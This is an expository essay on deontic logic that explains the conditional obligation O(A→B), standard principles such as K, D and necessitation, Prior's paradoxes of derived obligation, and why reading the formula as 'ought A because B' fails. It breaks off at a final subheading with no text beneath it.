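# Conditional obligation O(A→B) and its misreading as "ought A because B"

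## "If", "ought" and the notation for them

Deontic logic studies reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. Many claims about these contain an "if". For example, it ought to be the case that if you promise to meet someone, you meet them. This rule forbids breaking such promises. People can misread it, especially when it is written in symbols, as the strange claim that you ought to promise because you will keep the promise. The rule doesn't recommend making promises, and someone who never makes one never breaks the rule.

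The usual notation for the rule is O(A→B), where A is "you promise to meet someone", B is "you meet them", the arrow is "if … then" and O is "it ought to be the case that". Both the arrow and the O mean less than the English words they replace.

### The arrow

The arrow is the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic. The truth of A→B depends only on whether A and B are true. In the table, ¬ is "not", ∨ is "or" and ∧ is "and".

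| A: you promise | B: you meet them | A→B | ¬A∨B | ¬(A∧¬B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The last three columns agree in every row, so the three formulas are equivalent. They can be read as "if you promise, you meet them", "either you don't promise or you meet them", and "you don't both promise and fail to meet them". The third wording is the safest to keep in mind because it has no "if" for a reader to misread.

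Logicians call A the antecedent and B the consequent. The conditional is false only in the row where you promised to meet her and did not. In both rows without a promise it is true, or "vacuously" true. So if you promised nothing to anyone, the table makes "if you promised to meet her, you turned into a swan" true, though no ordinary speaker would accept it. Most philosophers of language have given up the material conditional as an account of the English word "if". The arrow in O(A→B) still means the material conditional, and several oddities of that formula come from the arrow and have nothing to do with obligation.

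### O and the ideal worlds

Logicians usually explain O in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete history of events, and ours is one of many. In the lecture notes *Deontic Logic*, a world is acceptable, or ideal, relative to some norms if nothing that happens in it violates them. OA is true when A holds in every ideal world. A is permitted, written PA, when A holds in at least one ideal world. So you may do something exactly when you have no obligation to refrain from it.

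On this reading, O(A→B) is true when A→B holds in every ideal world. If A is "you promise to meet someone" and B is "you turn up", then in no ideal world do you make the promise and fail to turn up. Our world need not be ideal, so OA does not imply A. The rule against breaking promises still applies when people break them.

O attaches to whole sentences, so "You ought to meet her" becomes "it ought to be the case that you meet her", which no longer shows whose duty it is. Suppose, as in the lecture notes, that Amy has promised to play with Betty, while Betty may have promised not to play with Amy. "It ought to be the case that Amy plays with Betty" doesn't show that the duty is Amy's. Some sentences with O are not about anybody's duty at all. McNamara's handbook survey *Deontic Logic* gives the example that early humans ought not to have exterminated the Neanderthals, a judgement no one can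 act on now. Some logicians add subscripts for agents, or an operator for "sees to it that". The promise rule concerns only one person's conduct, so plain O is enough for it.

English also distinguishes what you ought to do from what you must do. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but it becomes a contradiction if O stands for "ought" and P for "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) concludes that the "can" of permission pairs with "must", and that logicians have mostly overlooked this. Below, "ought" and "obligatory" both have the strict sense, in which failing to do what you ought to do is a violation.

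The ideal-worlds definition needs a repair, because it fails to imply that you ought to save a drowning baby you are walking past. In some worlds without violations, you save no baby because none fell into the pond. The lecture notes therefore hold the relevant circumstances fixed, often everything that nobody can change any longer, and consider the best of the remaining worlds. But if robbers have injured someone, the robbery is part of every remaining world, including the best ones, where a passer-by helps the victim. So "it ought to be the case that the robbery took place" comes out true, although this doesn't count in favour of robbery. Similarly, O applies trivially to a promise you made yesterday, because it is settled. The problem does not arise while you are still free not to make the promise, and the simple definition then works well enough for the rule.

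### Three principles

Standard deontic logic adds three principles about O to ordinary propositional logic. Logicians call the first one K:

O(A→B) → (OA → OB)

According to K, if a conditional ought to hold and its antecedent ought to hold, then its consequent ought to hold as well, so O distributes over the arrow. If O(A→B) and OA both hold, then A→B and A are true in every ideal world. By the truth table for →, B is also true in every ideal world, which gives OB. In the promise example, K lets us derive "you ought to meet her" from the rule only if we add the premise that you *ought* to promise; the premise that you *did* promise is not enough.

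The second principle, D, is that obligations do not contradict each other:

OA → ¬O¬A

By D, if you ought to meet her, it is not the case that you ought not to meet her. D holds as long as there is at least one ideal world, since A and ¬A cannot both be true in it. If there were no ideal world, everything would be obligatory and nothing would be permitted.

D seems to have counterexamples in real life. Suppose you promise Jones to meet him now, and under pressure you promise Smith that you won't meet Jones. The common reply is to distinguish a prima facie obligation, which other considerations can override, from an all-things-considered obligation. If you have promised to cook dinner and your child has an accident, you still have a prima facie obligation to cook, but all things considered you should go to the hospital. D is plausible for all-things-considered obligations. It is less clear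 what to say about two promises of equal weight, and some logicians would rather let obligations conflict, but deleting D is not enough. Suppose OA and O¬A, and let C be any statement. The formula ¬A→(A→C) is a logical truth, so it is obligatory by the principle of necessitation (the last of the three). By K and O¬A we get O(A→C), and by K and OA we get OC, so a single conflict would make everything obligatory. Logics that tolerate conflicts therefore have to weaken something else as well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

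Necessitation is the rule of inference that if A is a theorem of logic, then OA is a theorem too, so logical truths are obligatory. For example, it ought to be the case that if you promise, you promise. In terms of worlds, the rule holds because a logical truth is true in all of them, including the ideal ones. The rule applies only to theorems and does not allow the step from "A is true" to "A ought to be true", which would make every crime that is committed obligatory.

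Logicians dispute necessitation. The sentence "nothing is obligatory" seems like it could be true, for example at a time when the universe contained no rational agents. Necessitation makes it always false, because there is always at least the obligation that you either promise or don't. Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 system started the modern subject, rejected the rule, as McNamara (2010) notes in *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. He instead adopted the principle that a tautologous act is not necessarily obligatory, according to the lecture slides *Logic of Norms*.

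Few people have defended necessitation as a truth about morality. Its main attraction is technical, because it makes O one of the well-studied operators of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The objection is also stronger when O is read as "obligatory" than when it is read as "it ought to be the case that". The claim that contradictions ought to be false is dull and has very little to do with what anyone should do, but it is hardly objectionable.

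K and necessitation together imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory, which matters for the promise rule. If A→B is a theorem, necessitation gives O(A→B), and K turns this into OA→OB. A conditional follows from the falsity of its antecedent and also from the truth of its consequent, so O(A→B) follows from O¬A and also from OB. The best-known paradoxes of O(A→B) start from these two inferences.

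### Obligation and reason, "if" and "because"

An obligation is a requirement, while a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something. Fine weather is a reason to go for a walk, but no one is obliged to go because of it. Obligations normally have reasons behind them, but stating an obligation does not state the reasons for it.

O doesn't represent the reasons for an obligation. Two people may both hold that promises ought to be kept, one because broken promises hurt those who relied on them, the other because God forbids breaking them. If they agree on which worlds are ideal, they agree on every formula O(…), and the notation doesn't show where they differ. The nearest thing to a reason in the logic so far is the prima facie obligation, which other such obligations can outweigh. The all-things-considered O expresses what is obligatory after that weighing.

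"If" and "because" differ in a similar way. "She waited because you promised to come" implies that you promised, that she waited, and that your promise explains why she waited. "If you promised to come, she waited" implies none of this. It can be true even if you made no promise and she didn't wait.

No combination of "not", "and", "or" and the arrow can express "because", since truth tables define all four. Suppose you promised to meet her and did. "You met her because you promised to" may well be true, but "You met her because copper conducts electricity" is false, even though the parts of both sentences are all true. The truth value of a "because" sentence therefore depends on more than the truth values of its parts. Putting O in front of a formula doesn't help, since that only applies the same truth table in more worlds.

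Logicians have run into this gap in their own definitions. In the 1950s, Alan Anderson proposed to define OA as "necessarily, if A fails, someone is liable to a sanction". One can read this as a bare equivalence, which is convenient for proofs, or as the explanation that a thing is obligatory *because* failing to do it makes one liable to punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition's formal usefulness does not depend on the explanatory claim, though its philosophical interest does. The formula is the same on both readings, so the explanatory claim needs a separate argument.

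In the case of the promise rule, it is correct to say that you ought to meet her because you promised. The promise explains the duty to meet. In the misreading, this order is reversed, and the meeting, which has not happened yet and may never happen, becomes the reason for a duty to promise.

### What to call the formulas

The phrase "conditional obligation" is ambiguous in the literature. Some writers mean O(A→B), an ordinary O in front of an arrow. Others, among them the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mean a single two-place operator, O(B/A), for "B is obligatory given A". The condition comes second, as in the notation for conditional probability. The formulas obey different laws, so a result about one may be false of the other. There is also A→OB, in which the "ought" sits inside the "if". From here on the names are these:

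| Formula | In words | Name |
|---|---|---|
| O(A→B) | It ought to be that: if you promise, you meet them | obligation of a conditional (wide scope) |
| A→OB | If you promise, then it ought to be that you meet them | narrow scope |
| O(B/A) | Given that you promise, it ought to be that you meet them | two-place obligation |

Confusion between these formulas is as old as deontic logic. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, and one of its five basic laws makes O(A→B) and A→OB equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* gives the objection. If you make no promise, A→OB is true by the truth table, whatever B is, but the truth of O(A→B) should not depend on what you do. Mally's system also had a worse problem. In 1939 Karl Menger showed that it makes "A ought to be the case" equivalent to "A is the case". Von Wright, who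 began again in 1951, also tried to build conditional duties out of a one-place operator and the material conditional. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* counts his attempt, like Mally's, as a failure.

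## What O(A→B) requires and what it leaves open

Let A again be "you promise to meet someone" and B "you meet them". The two can combine in four ways, and O(A→B) rules out one of them.

| | You meet them | You don't meet them |
|---|---|---|
| **You promise** | kept promise: complies | broken promise: violates |
| **You don't promise** | unpromised meeting: complies | no promise, no meeting: complies |

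Suppose A is "you promise to turn up" and B is "you turn up". You can comply with O(A→B) by keeping the promise or by never making it. If you never make it, this rule neither requires you to turn up nor forbids it.

In his 1951 paper, von Wright states the same rule as a prohibition. He calls two acts morally incompatible if doing both is forbidden, and his example is giving a promise and not keeping it. O(A→B) then means the same as ¬P(A∧¬B), so you are not allowed to both promise to meet and fail to meet. He also gives a case in which only the combination is forbidden. You are free to promise someone a thing or not, and free to give it or not, but you are not allowed to promise it and then not give it.

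You can satisfy the rule "if you make a promise, keep it" without making any promises. Someone who makes a hundred promises and keeps them all satisfies it no better than someone who makes none, while someone who keeps ninety-nine and breaks one violates it. The person who makes no promises may be missing something valuable, but you need another principle to show that.

The hermit satisfies the conditional only because its antecedent is never true, which is called vacuous satisfaction. This is usually innocent. People without guns, for example, comply with every rule about storing guns. Vacuous satisfaction also includes cases where agents deliberately avoid the condition of a rule they would rather not follow.

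Satisfying a conditional vacuously in our world doesn't show that any rule is in force. The hermit also satisfies "if you promise to meet someone, you insult them", and there is no such rule. Whether O(A→B) is true depends on the ideal worlds. Most of the trouble with the formula arises when no ideal world contains A. O(A→B) is then vacuously true too, whatever B is.

### Seven ways for the rule to hold

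O(A→B) rules out broken promises in the ideal worlds but doesn't settle which of the other three combinations occur there. By principle D there is at least one ideal world, so at least one of the three must occur, which leaves seven possibilities. In the table, "optional" means that both the act and its omission are permitted.

| Combinations that occur in ideal worlds | Promising (A) | Meeting (B) |
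|---|---|---|
| kept promise | obligatory | obligatory |
| unpromised meeting | forbidden | obligatory |
| no promise, no meeting | forbidden | forbidden |
| kept promise; unpromised meeting | optional | obligatory |
| kept promise; no promise, no meeting | optional | optional |
| unpromised meeting; no promise, no meeting | forbidden | optional |
| all three | optional | optional |

O(A→B) is true in all seven rows. Promising (A) is obligatory in only one of them and meeting (B) in only three, so neither OA nor OB follows from O(A→B).

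O(A→B) can hold when both OA and OB fail. Let A be "you promise" and B be "you turn up", and suppose there are two ideal worlds. In one you promise and turn up, and in the other you do neither. A→B is true in both, so O(A→B) holds. A and B are both false in the second world, so OA and OB fail.

The same model shows that A→OB doesn't follow either. If we add our own world, in which you have promised, A is true there, but OB is still false because there is an ideal world in which you don't meet anyone. So A→OB is false although O(A→B) is true. This may seem perverse, since you did promise, but the simple definition of O considers all ideal worlds, including those in which you made no promise. If we hold the settled past fixed, every remaining world contains your promise, and if O(A→B) still holds among those worlds, OB holds too. But OB then follows only because we held the promise fixed, which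 O(A→B) doesn't itself require.

The rule can also hold when A is forbidden. Suppose a clinic forbids its doctors from promising to see a patient on a particular day, because emergencies come up, but lets them see patients whenever they have time. In an ideal world, a doctor makes no such promise and may or may not see the patient. O¬A is true, and so is O(A→B), because no ideal world contains a broken promise. By D, OA is false. Since O(A→B) can be true while A is forbidden, it can't mean that A ought to be done. Inferring OA from O(A→B) is therefore an error, though English makes it an understandable one.

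### What follows with another premise

Given the rule, principle K takes us straight from OA to OB: if you ought to promise, you ought to meet. The other useful premise is that you ought *not* to meet. Here the proof needs K twice, because we first have to turn the conditional around:

1. O(A→B) (premise)
2. O¬B (premise)
3. O((A→B) → (¬B→¬A)) (necessitation, since the part inside O is a theorem)
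4. O(¬B→¬A) (from 1 and 3 by K)
5. O¬A (from 2 and 4 by K)

For example, if a lawyer ought not to meet a juror during the trial, she ought not to promise the juror a meeting. The table gives the same results. OA is true only in the row where every ideal world contains a kept promise, and OB is also true in that row. O¬B is true only in the row with no promise and no meeting, and O¬A is also true in that row.

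Von Wright lists the second result among his laws of commitment and explains that if you ought to keep your promises, a promise to do something forbidden is itself forbidden. He extends this to choices, so that if A commits you to doing B or C, and both are forbidden, then A is forbidden. He credits the philosopher Peter Geach with pointing out that Aquinas had discussed this case. According to Aquinas, nobody is obliged without qualification to choose between forbidden alternatives, but people can get themselves into that position by first doing something wrong.

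Permission also transfers from A to B. If you may promise, some ideal world contains your promise. By O(A→B), that world also contains the meeting, so you may meet. In von Wright's words, "doing the permitted can never commit us to do the forbidden."

Adding OB as a premise does not settle whether A is obligatory, forbidden or optional. In the three rows where meeting is obligatory, promising is obligatory in one, forbidden in another and optional in the third. So we can't infer a duty to promise to meet someone from a duty to meet them.

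O(A→B) alone also entails O((A∧C)→B) for any C, because a world without broken promises has no broken promises in special circumstances either. The lecture notes on deontic logic give an unwelcome instance. Suppose you must call your parents if you promised to. Then you must also call them if you promised to and know that the call will set off a bomb wired to their phone. A defender of O(A→B) could answer that attaching the bomb is itself forbidden, so no ideal world contains one and the new formula is vacuously true. But then it is also vacuously true that you ought *not* to call if you promised to and know about the bomb, so neither formula settles whether you should call in that situation.

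### Prior's paradoxes of derived obligation

The philosopher Arthur Prior raised the best-known objection in a two-page note, *The Paradoxes of Derived Obligation* (1954). It starts from two entailments. If A is forbidden, O(A→B) is true for every B:

1. ¬A → (A→B) (theorem, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true)
2. O(¬A → (A→B)) (from 1 by necessitation)
3. O¬A → O(A→B) (from 2 by K)

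And if B is obligatory, O(A→B) is true for every A:

1. B → (A→B) (theorem, since a conditional with a true consequent is true)
2. O(B → (A→B)) (from 1 by necessitation)
3. OB → O(A→B) (from 2 by K)

If we read O(A→B) as "A commits you to B", these theorems have strange instances. The narrow-scope formula A→OB is no better under that reading, because it follows from ¬A by the truth table alone, and also from OB. McNamara (2010), in *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment (Prior 1954)*, describes the problems with both formulas and gives the headstand examples used below.

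| Entailment | Instance |
|---|---|
| O¬A entails O(A→B) | You ought not to steal. So stealing commits you to adultery. |
| OB entails O(A→B) | You ought to pay your rent. So whistling commits you to paying your rent. |
| ¬A entails A→OB | I am not standing on my head. So my standing on my head commits me to giving you all my money. |
| OB entails A→OB | I ought to call you. So my standing on my head commits me to calling you. |

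The rent example sounds odd mostly because of the word "commits". Most people would accept that if you ought to pay your rent whatever else you do, you ought to pay it even if you whistle. The stealing example is worse, and according to Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, it was the one that troubled Prior. Prior thought it suggested a "might-as-well-be-hanged-for-a-sheep-as-a-lamb morality", in which one wrong act commits you to any other.

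The headstand example with the money seems worse still. O(A→B) holds vacuously only if A is forbidden, and headstands are not. A→OB holds vacuously whenever nobody is doing one, so whether an act would commit you to something depends on whether you perform it. A→OB also allows inferences from your duties to your conduct, as the lecture notes show with the sentence "if you smoke, you must smoke outside". If its form is A→OB and you have no duty to smoke outside, it follows that you don't smoke, even though nobody can find out whether you smoke by reading the rules.

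O(A→B) has its own problem with sentences of this kind, because it is true whenever A is forbidden, whatever B is. Suppose a country sets a deadline for tax returns but has no fine for missing it. Missing the deadline is forbidden, so "it ought to be that if you miss the deadline, you pay a fine" is still true, and so is the same sentence with "receive a medal" in place of "pay a fine".

### Why commitment is more than O(A→B)

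Prior's objection applies to von Wright's 1951 definition of commitment, which says that doing A commits us to doing B if A→B is obligatory. The promise example makes this definition look right, because giving a promise commits you to keeping it, and giving it without keeping it is forbidden.

The definition works in one direction, since doing A without B is plausibly forbidden if A commits you to B. But A∧¬B can also be forbidden without any link between A and B, because it is forbidden whenever A is forbidden on its own or omitting B is. In the promise case, neither A nor omitting B is forbidden on its own, so only the link makes the combination forbidden, and it is easy to think that the formula expresses that link.

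Von Wright rejected necessitation, which the derivations above use, but the same result follows in his system by another route. If stealing is forbidden, then stealing together with anything else is forbidden, including stealing without committing adultery. By his definitions, this means that stealing commits you to adultery.

Prior had a good test for what O(A→B) lacks. Suppose a wrong act commits you to making amends, as theft plausibly commits the thief to returning the goods. A thief who keeps the goods then commits a further wrong, but a thief who stays faithful to his wife does not. O(A→B) can't express this difference because it divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones, and a world with a theft in it is non-ideal whatever the thief does next.

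Hansen recounts that in 1956 von Wright called Prior's objection a "real difficulty", gave up O(A→B) as the expression of conditional obligation, and introduced the first two-place operator. Much later, von Wright went back to his original formula.

### A true statement, but a weak one

The formula, as opposed to the definition, has a good defence. O(steal→commit adultery) means that it is forbidden to steal without committing adultery, which is true because stealing is forbidden. It sounds outrageous only when we read "commits you to" into it. Hansen uses a similar example for another purpose. If stealing is forbidden, then it is forbidden to steal and be a reader of Proust. Hardly anyone would object to that inference, but its conclusion is equivalent to "it ought to be that if you steal, you are not a reader of Proust", which has the form that Prior found troublesome.

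The defence is easier to accept once we specify what O means. Hilpinen and McNamara's historical survey of deontic logic traces one reading back to Leibniz, for whom the obligatory is what is necessary for being a good person. Stig Kanger later similarly read OA as meaning that A follows from the requirements of morality. On this reading, O(A→B) means that A→B is necessary for meeting all the requirements, and necessary conditions can be very weak. If you can't meet them all without refraining from theft, then you can't meet them all without either refraining from theft or committing adultery, but it doesn't follow that adultery would help. Hansen adds that the paradox is equally harmless if OA means that failing to do A brings a sanction, since people who steal but don't commit adultery are usually punishable too.

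The weak statement sounds wrong because someone who knows that stealing is forbidden, but tells you only that you mustn't steal without committing adultery, leaves out the important part and makes adultery sound relevant. The lecture notes defend obligatory tautologies similarly, arguing that "it ought to either rain or not rain" may be pointless to say without being false.

Not everyone finds this kind of defence satisfying. Ross's paradox (1941), in which "you ought to post the letter" entails "you ought to post it or burn it", has the same logical form, and the usual reply is that this is no stranger than the step from "p" to "p or q". Von Wright (1967) wrote in *Deontic Logics* that he had tried to be pleased with that reply, "but never quite successfully". One source of unease, which Hansen describes for imperatives, is that even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived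 ones. A thief who commits adultery satisfies O(steal→commit adultery), which is derived from the prohibition of theft. Satisfying it counts for nothing, since he has still violated that prohibition, but it is strange to have an obligation that nobody should bother to satisfy for its own sake.

The alternative is to change the logic so that Prior's entailment fails, and this has turned out to be hard to do cleanly. Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 to restrict the step from O(X∧Y) to OX. It would be allowed only if Y could be true, and could also be false, while X was false. This blocks the usual derivation, in which X is "if you steal, you commit adultery" and Y is "you don't steal": if X is false you are stealing, so Y can't be true. But Hansen showed that the paradox returns as soon as you have one unrelated duty, such as writing a letter. "You don't steal and you write the letter" is equivalent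 to the conjunction of two parts:

- X: if you steal, you commit adultery.
- Y: if you steal, you don't commit adultery, and you write the letter.

A faithful thief makes X false. If he writes the letter, Y is true, and if he doesn't, Y is false. So Danielsson's condition is met, and stealing again commits you to adultery. The prohibition of theft by itself also no longer implies that theft by readers of Proust is forbidden. The lecture notes describe a more radical option, neighbourhood semantics, in which a model specifies directly which propositions are obligatory, and what follows from an obligatory proposition need not be obligatory. Prior's entailment fails in this semantics, but so do many inferences we want to keep, unless we add further conditions.

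It seems better to keep the formula but stop using it to express commitment. The defence shows that O(A→B) is true in Prior's cases, but the formula is still uninformative in them. If stealing is forbidden, then O(steal→commit adultery) and O(steal→don't commit adultery) are both true. Together they are equivalent to the prohibition of stealing, and they give someone who has already stolen no guidance about what to do next.

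## "Ought A because B": the misreading and why it fails

"Ought A because B" is a description of an error, not an established name for it. The phrase covers three mistakes, which are named separately here because they need different replies.

| Name | The mistake | In the promise example |
|---|---|---|
| bare inference | From O(A→B), infer OA | Promises ought to be kept, so you ought to promise to meet her. |
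| backward inference | From O(A→B) and OB, infer OA | Promises ought to be kept and you ought to meet her, so you ought to promise to meet her. |
| because reading | Take O(A→B) itself to mean that A ought to be done and that B is the reason | You ought to promise to meet her because you will meet her. |

The bare inference and the backward inference are claims about what follows from the formula, so a single countermodel can refute either one, whereas the "because" reading is a claim about what the formula means.

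### A model with one world

The table of seven possibilities in the last section contains a countermodel to both inferences. Suppose there is only one world, it is ideal, and in it you meet her without having promised to. Then O(A→B) and OB are true but OA is false, so both inferences have true premises and a false conclusion.

This situation is ordinary. A judge ought to attend a hearing, and she ought not to make private promises about it to one of the parties. If she did promise a party that she would attend, she would still have to attend. The promise and the attendance concern the same hearing, so restricting the inferences to cases where A is relevant to B wouldn't help.

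A world with no promise and no meeting would also be a counterexample to the bare inference, but not to the backward inference, because OB is false there.

### Adding the inferences as rules

Adding either of the two inferences to standard deontic logic as a new rule, on the grounds that the logic is too weak, makes the system inconsistent. Let ⊤ stand for any logical truth, such as "you meet her or you don't".

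1. A→⊤ (theorem, since a conditional with a true consequent is true)
2. O(A→⊤) (from 1 by necessitation)
3. O⊤ (by necessitation, since ⊤ is a theorem)
4. OA (from 2 by the bare inference, or from 2 and 3 by the backward inference)

The proof uses nothing about A, so everything is obligatory. The same steps with ¬A in place of A give O¬A. But by D, OA implies ¬O¬A, which contradicts O¬A.

Dropping D makes the system with the new rule consistent, but everything is still obligatory in it, including contradictions. The only models left are those without any ideal worlds, in which nothing is permitted. This is worse than the collapse in Mally's system, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A is obligatory if and only if A is the case, so nothing false is obligatory.

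We could also drop necessitation, as von Wright did in 1951. This blocks the proof above, but ordinary duties cause the same trouble. Prior's two entailments from the last section also hold in von Wright's system. If you ought to pay your rent, then it ought to be that if you whistle, you pay your rent. By the backward inference, you ought to whistle. The same argument with "you don't whistle" shows that you also ought not to whistle. One duty therefore makes everything obligatory.

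The bare inference has a similar problem with prohibitions. If you ought not to steal, then O(steal→B) is true for any B, and the bare inference gives "you ought to steal". Every forbidden act therefore becomes obligatory, but D rules out an act being both, so nothing can be forbidden. Nothing can be obligatory either, because an obligation to do something is a prohibition on omitting it.

So without necessitation, both rules are consistent with D only if there are no obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* mention a common view that necessitation excludes only normative systems with no normative force. Giving up necessitation therefore helps the misreading only where there are no obligations.

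### What "because" adds

"You ought to promise to meet her because you will meet her" makes three claims: you ought to promise, you will meet her, and the meeting explains why you ought to promise. The first claim doesn't follow from O(A→B), so the bare inference fails. The formula doesn't contain the other two claims either.

The formula doesn't imply B. Even OB wouldn't, since people often fail to do what they ought to do.

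O(A→B) also doesn't imply that B explains why A ought to be done, even when OA and B are both true. Suppose a restaurant requires its waiters to promise on Friday that they will work on Saturday. A waiter ought to promise (OA), he ought to keep the promise (O(A→B)), and he will work on Saturday (B). But he ought to promise because the manager has to plan the shifts, not because he will work on Saturday. If he were going to come but told no one, the manager would still be unable to plan the shifts on Friday.

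O(A→B) is the wrong formula for "ought A because B", even in cases where "ought A because B" is true. For example, "You ought to take an umbrella because it will rain" is a good explanation of advice by a future event, so the problem isn't that B lies in the future. But if A is "you take an umbrella" and B is "it rains", then O(A→B) means that it ought to be that if you take an umbrella, it rains. The conditional behind the advice goes the other way, from rain to taking an umbrella.

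Replacing "because" with "so that" weakens the "because" reading, since "you ought to promise so that you will meet her" doesn't imply that you will meet her. But it does imply that promising helps bring the meeting about and that the meeting is worth bringing about, neither of which O(A→B) implies.

### The order of the letters

The explanations below for why someone might read the formula this way are mostly conjectures. The notations and fallacies involved are well documented, but the step from them to this misreading isn't.

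One likely source of the misreading is the slash notation for two-place obligation, which puts the condition second, so that O(A/B) means "A is obligatory given B". This differs from O(A→B) by one symbol, and a reader used to the slash may take B to be the condition in both. The order also varies between writers. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot put the condition first, as in O[A]B, and Parent has to rearrange their formula when he quotes them in *Why be Afraid of Identity?*

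"Given" is ambiguous, which can lead a reader to "because". It can introduce a supposition, as in "given a fair coin, heads has probability one half", or mean "since", as in "given that you're here, you may as well help". *Directional Bias* (Silva, 2021) reports that logic textbooks list "B because A", "B given A" and "since A, B" among the ways of expressing a conditional. "Because" and "since" imply that both parts are true, so they don't belong on that list if the conditional is material.

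A is the condition in all the forms that Silva lists, so the list alone would lead a reader from O(A→B) to "ought B because A". The reader would also have to swap the letters to arrive at "ought A because B". A reader who only swaps the letters still doesn't get OA, because "A is obligatory given B" leaves open whether B is the case.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

If A→B is true, then A is sufficient for B, and B is necessary for A. The backward inference would make sense if A were necessary for B. If you ought to do B and can't do B without A, it is natural to conclude that you ought to do A.

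Inferring A from A→B and B is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. The backward inference commits this fallacy inside every ideal world. Godden and Zenker (2015) argue in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* that, on a common interpretation of "if", the premises don't support the conclusion without additional premises.

Sometimes the context supplies the missing premise. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten pounds" usually suggests that you get nothing if you don't mow it, so people hear "if" as "if and only if". If the promise rule were O(A↔B), where ↔ is "if and only if", then OB would imply OA. But nobody holds that rule, which would forbid meeting anyone you hadn't promised to meet.

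The valid argument that resembles the backward inference has the arrow the other way round:

1. O(B→A) (premise)
2. OB (premise)
3. OA (from 1 and 2 by K)

Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, traces this kind of reasoning to a 1913 essay by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré's pattern is "do this; one can't do this without doing that; so do that". In Hansen's example, someone orders you to open a door you can't open without unlocking it first, and you conclude that you should unlock it. If B is "you open the door" and A is "you unlock it", the connecting premise is B→A.

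This premise is a fact about doors, whereas the valid argument needs O(B→A). Kanger's definition of obligation connects the two. He defines OA as □(d→A), where d means that all normative demands are met and □ means "necessarily". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, □(B→A) → (OB → OA) is then a theorem, because if d necessitates B and B necessitates A, then d necessitates A. If we start from □(A→B) instead, d and A each necessitate B, and it doesn't follow that d necessitates A.

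The valid argument can also have unwelcome conclusions. Hansen takes an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which you ought to support your aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody. It seems to follow that you ought to rob somebody. But we can avoid this conclusion by rejecting a premise. If robbery is forbidden and is the only way to support your parents, you have no all-things-considered duty to support them. One could instead change Poincaré's pattern to "one can't *legally* do this without doing that". As Hansen points out, the second premise is then partly normative, and Poincaré had wanted it to come from science alone.

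### Means and ends

*Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) states the means-goal premise of practical reasoning as "We should do X, because X leads to Y, and Y is desirable." People use such arguments all the time, and the wording is nearly the same as "ought A because B". A reader who takes the arrow in O(A→B) to mean "leads to" may therefore read the formula as the same sort of advice.

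Hansen compares two things a teacher could tell a student. "Try for an A in English, so try for top marks in something" follows logically, but it is hard to see why anyone would say it. "Try for top marks in something, so try for an A in English" is sensible advice, although the student could just as well aim for an A in history. In Hansen's view, this second "so" indicates a motive rather than a logical consequence. He tests this by replacing "so" with "it follows logically from this". The replacement works for ordinary deductions but sounds wrong when the first sentence only motivates or explains the second.

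The sensible version has the form of the backward inference. You ought to get top marks somewhere, an A in English would be enough, so you ought to aim for it. The same form appears in Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, where he compares two kinds of reasoning:

| | Necessary means | Sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| You want | B | B |
| You believe | B→A | A→B |
| You do | A | A |

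Modus ponens, the step from B→A and B to A, supports reasoning to a necessary means, but no rule of propositional logic supports reasoning to a sufficient means. Small argues that reasoning to a sufficient means is nevertheless common and legitimate. If you are hungry and eat a sandwich, you have acted reasonably even though you could have eaten something else.

His main example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man over 60 knows that vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripes are full of it. He sees some tripes and eats them. He has reasoned well, but nothing required him to eat the tripes, since he could have taken vitamin pills. Further facts could undermine the argument, for example that he is a vegetarian or that somebody else was going to eat the tripes. So this kind of reasoning can show that an action has a point without showing that it is obligatory.

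#### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

In 1966, the philosopher Anthony Kenny tried to develop a logic of sufficient means. He wanted rules that never lead from a plan that satisfies our desires to one that doesn't, just as ordinary rules of inference never lead from truth to falsehood. Following Small, let B! mean "let it be the case that B". Kenny's logic reverses the direction of ordinary inference, so if A entails B, then A! follows from B!. For example, from "let me drive to work or take the train" we can infer "let me drive to work".

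In Kenny's logic, facts can serve as additional premises. A and A→B together entail B, so A! follows from B! and A→B. The backward inference is therefore valid in this logic when "!" replaces O.

It doesn't cause a collapse there because A! means only that A is a satisfactory plan. "Drive to work" and "take the train to work" can both be satisfactory even though you can't do both. Obligations that exclude each other, however, would violate D.

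Small reports several of Anscombe's objections to Kenny's logic. One is that it leaves out necessary means. Unlocking a door doesn't entail opening it, so "unlock it" doesn't follow from "open it", and Anscombe found this exclusion comical. Another is that it lets us add anything we like to a plan, because A∧B entails B. In Hansen's version of this objection, "open the door" yields "open the door and wear a tie today". Kenny's logic also lets us infer "open the door and don't open it", since a contradiction entails everything.

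Planning by Kenny's rules and then writing the result with the O of standard deontic logic makes everything obligatory, although neither logic does so by itself. Kenny's logic lets us go from "open the door" to "open the door and wear a tie", but not from there to "wear a tie", because A! doesn't follow from (A∧B)!. Standard deontic logic allows that last step, because O(A∧B) implies OA. We could derive "don't wear a tie" in the same way.

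Anscombe's deepest objection, according to Small, was that we don't need a special logic of planning. Suppose certain substances make plants grow spectacularly. A gardener who wants such growth can reason back to putting the substances in the soil. A scientist who knows that the substances are in the soil can reason forward to the growth. They use the same conditionals for different purposes. This seems right, and it explains why the backward inference feels familiar, because planners go from B to A all the time. The action they arrive at is worth doing, but it may be only one option among many.

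#### Can the chosen means become necessary?

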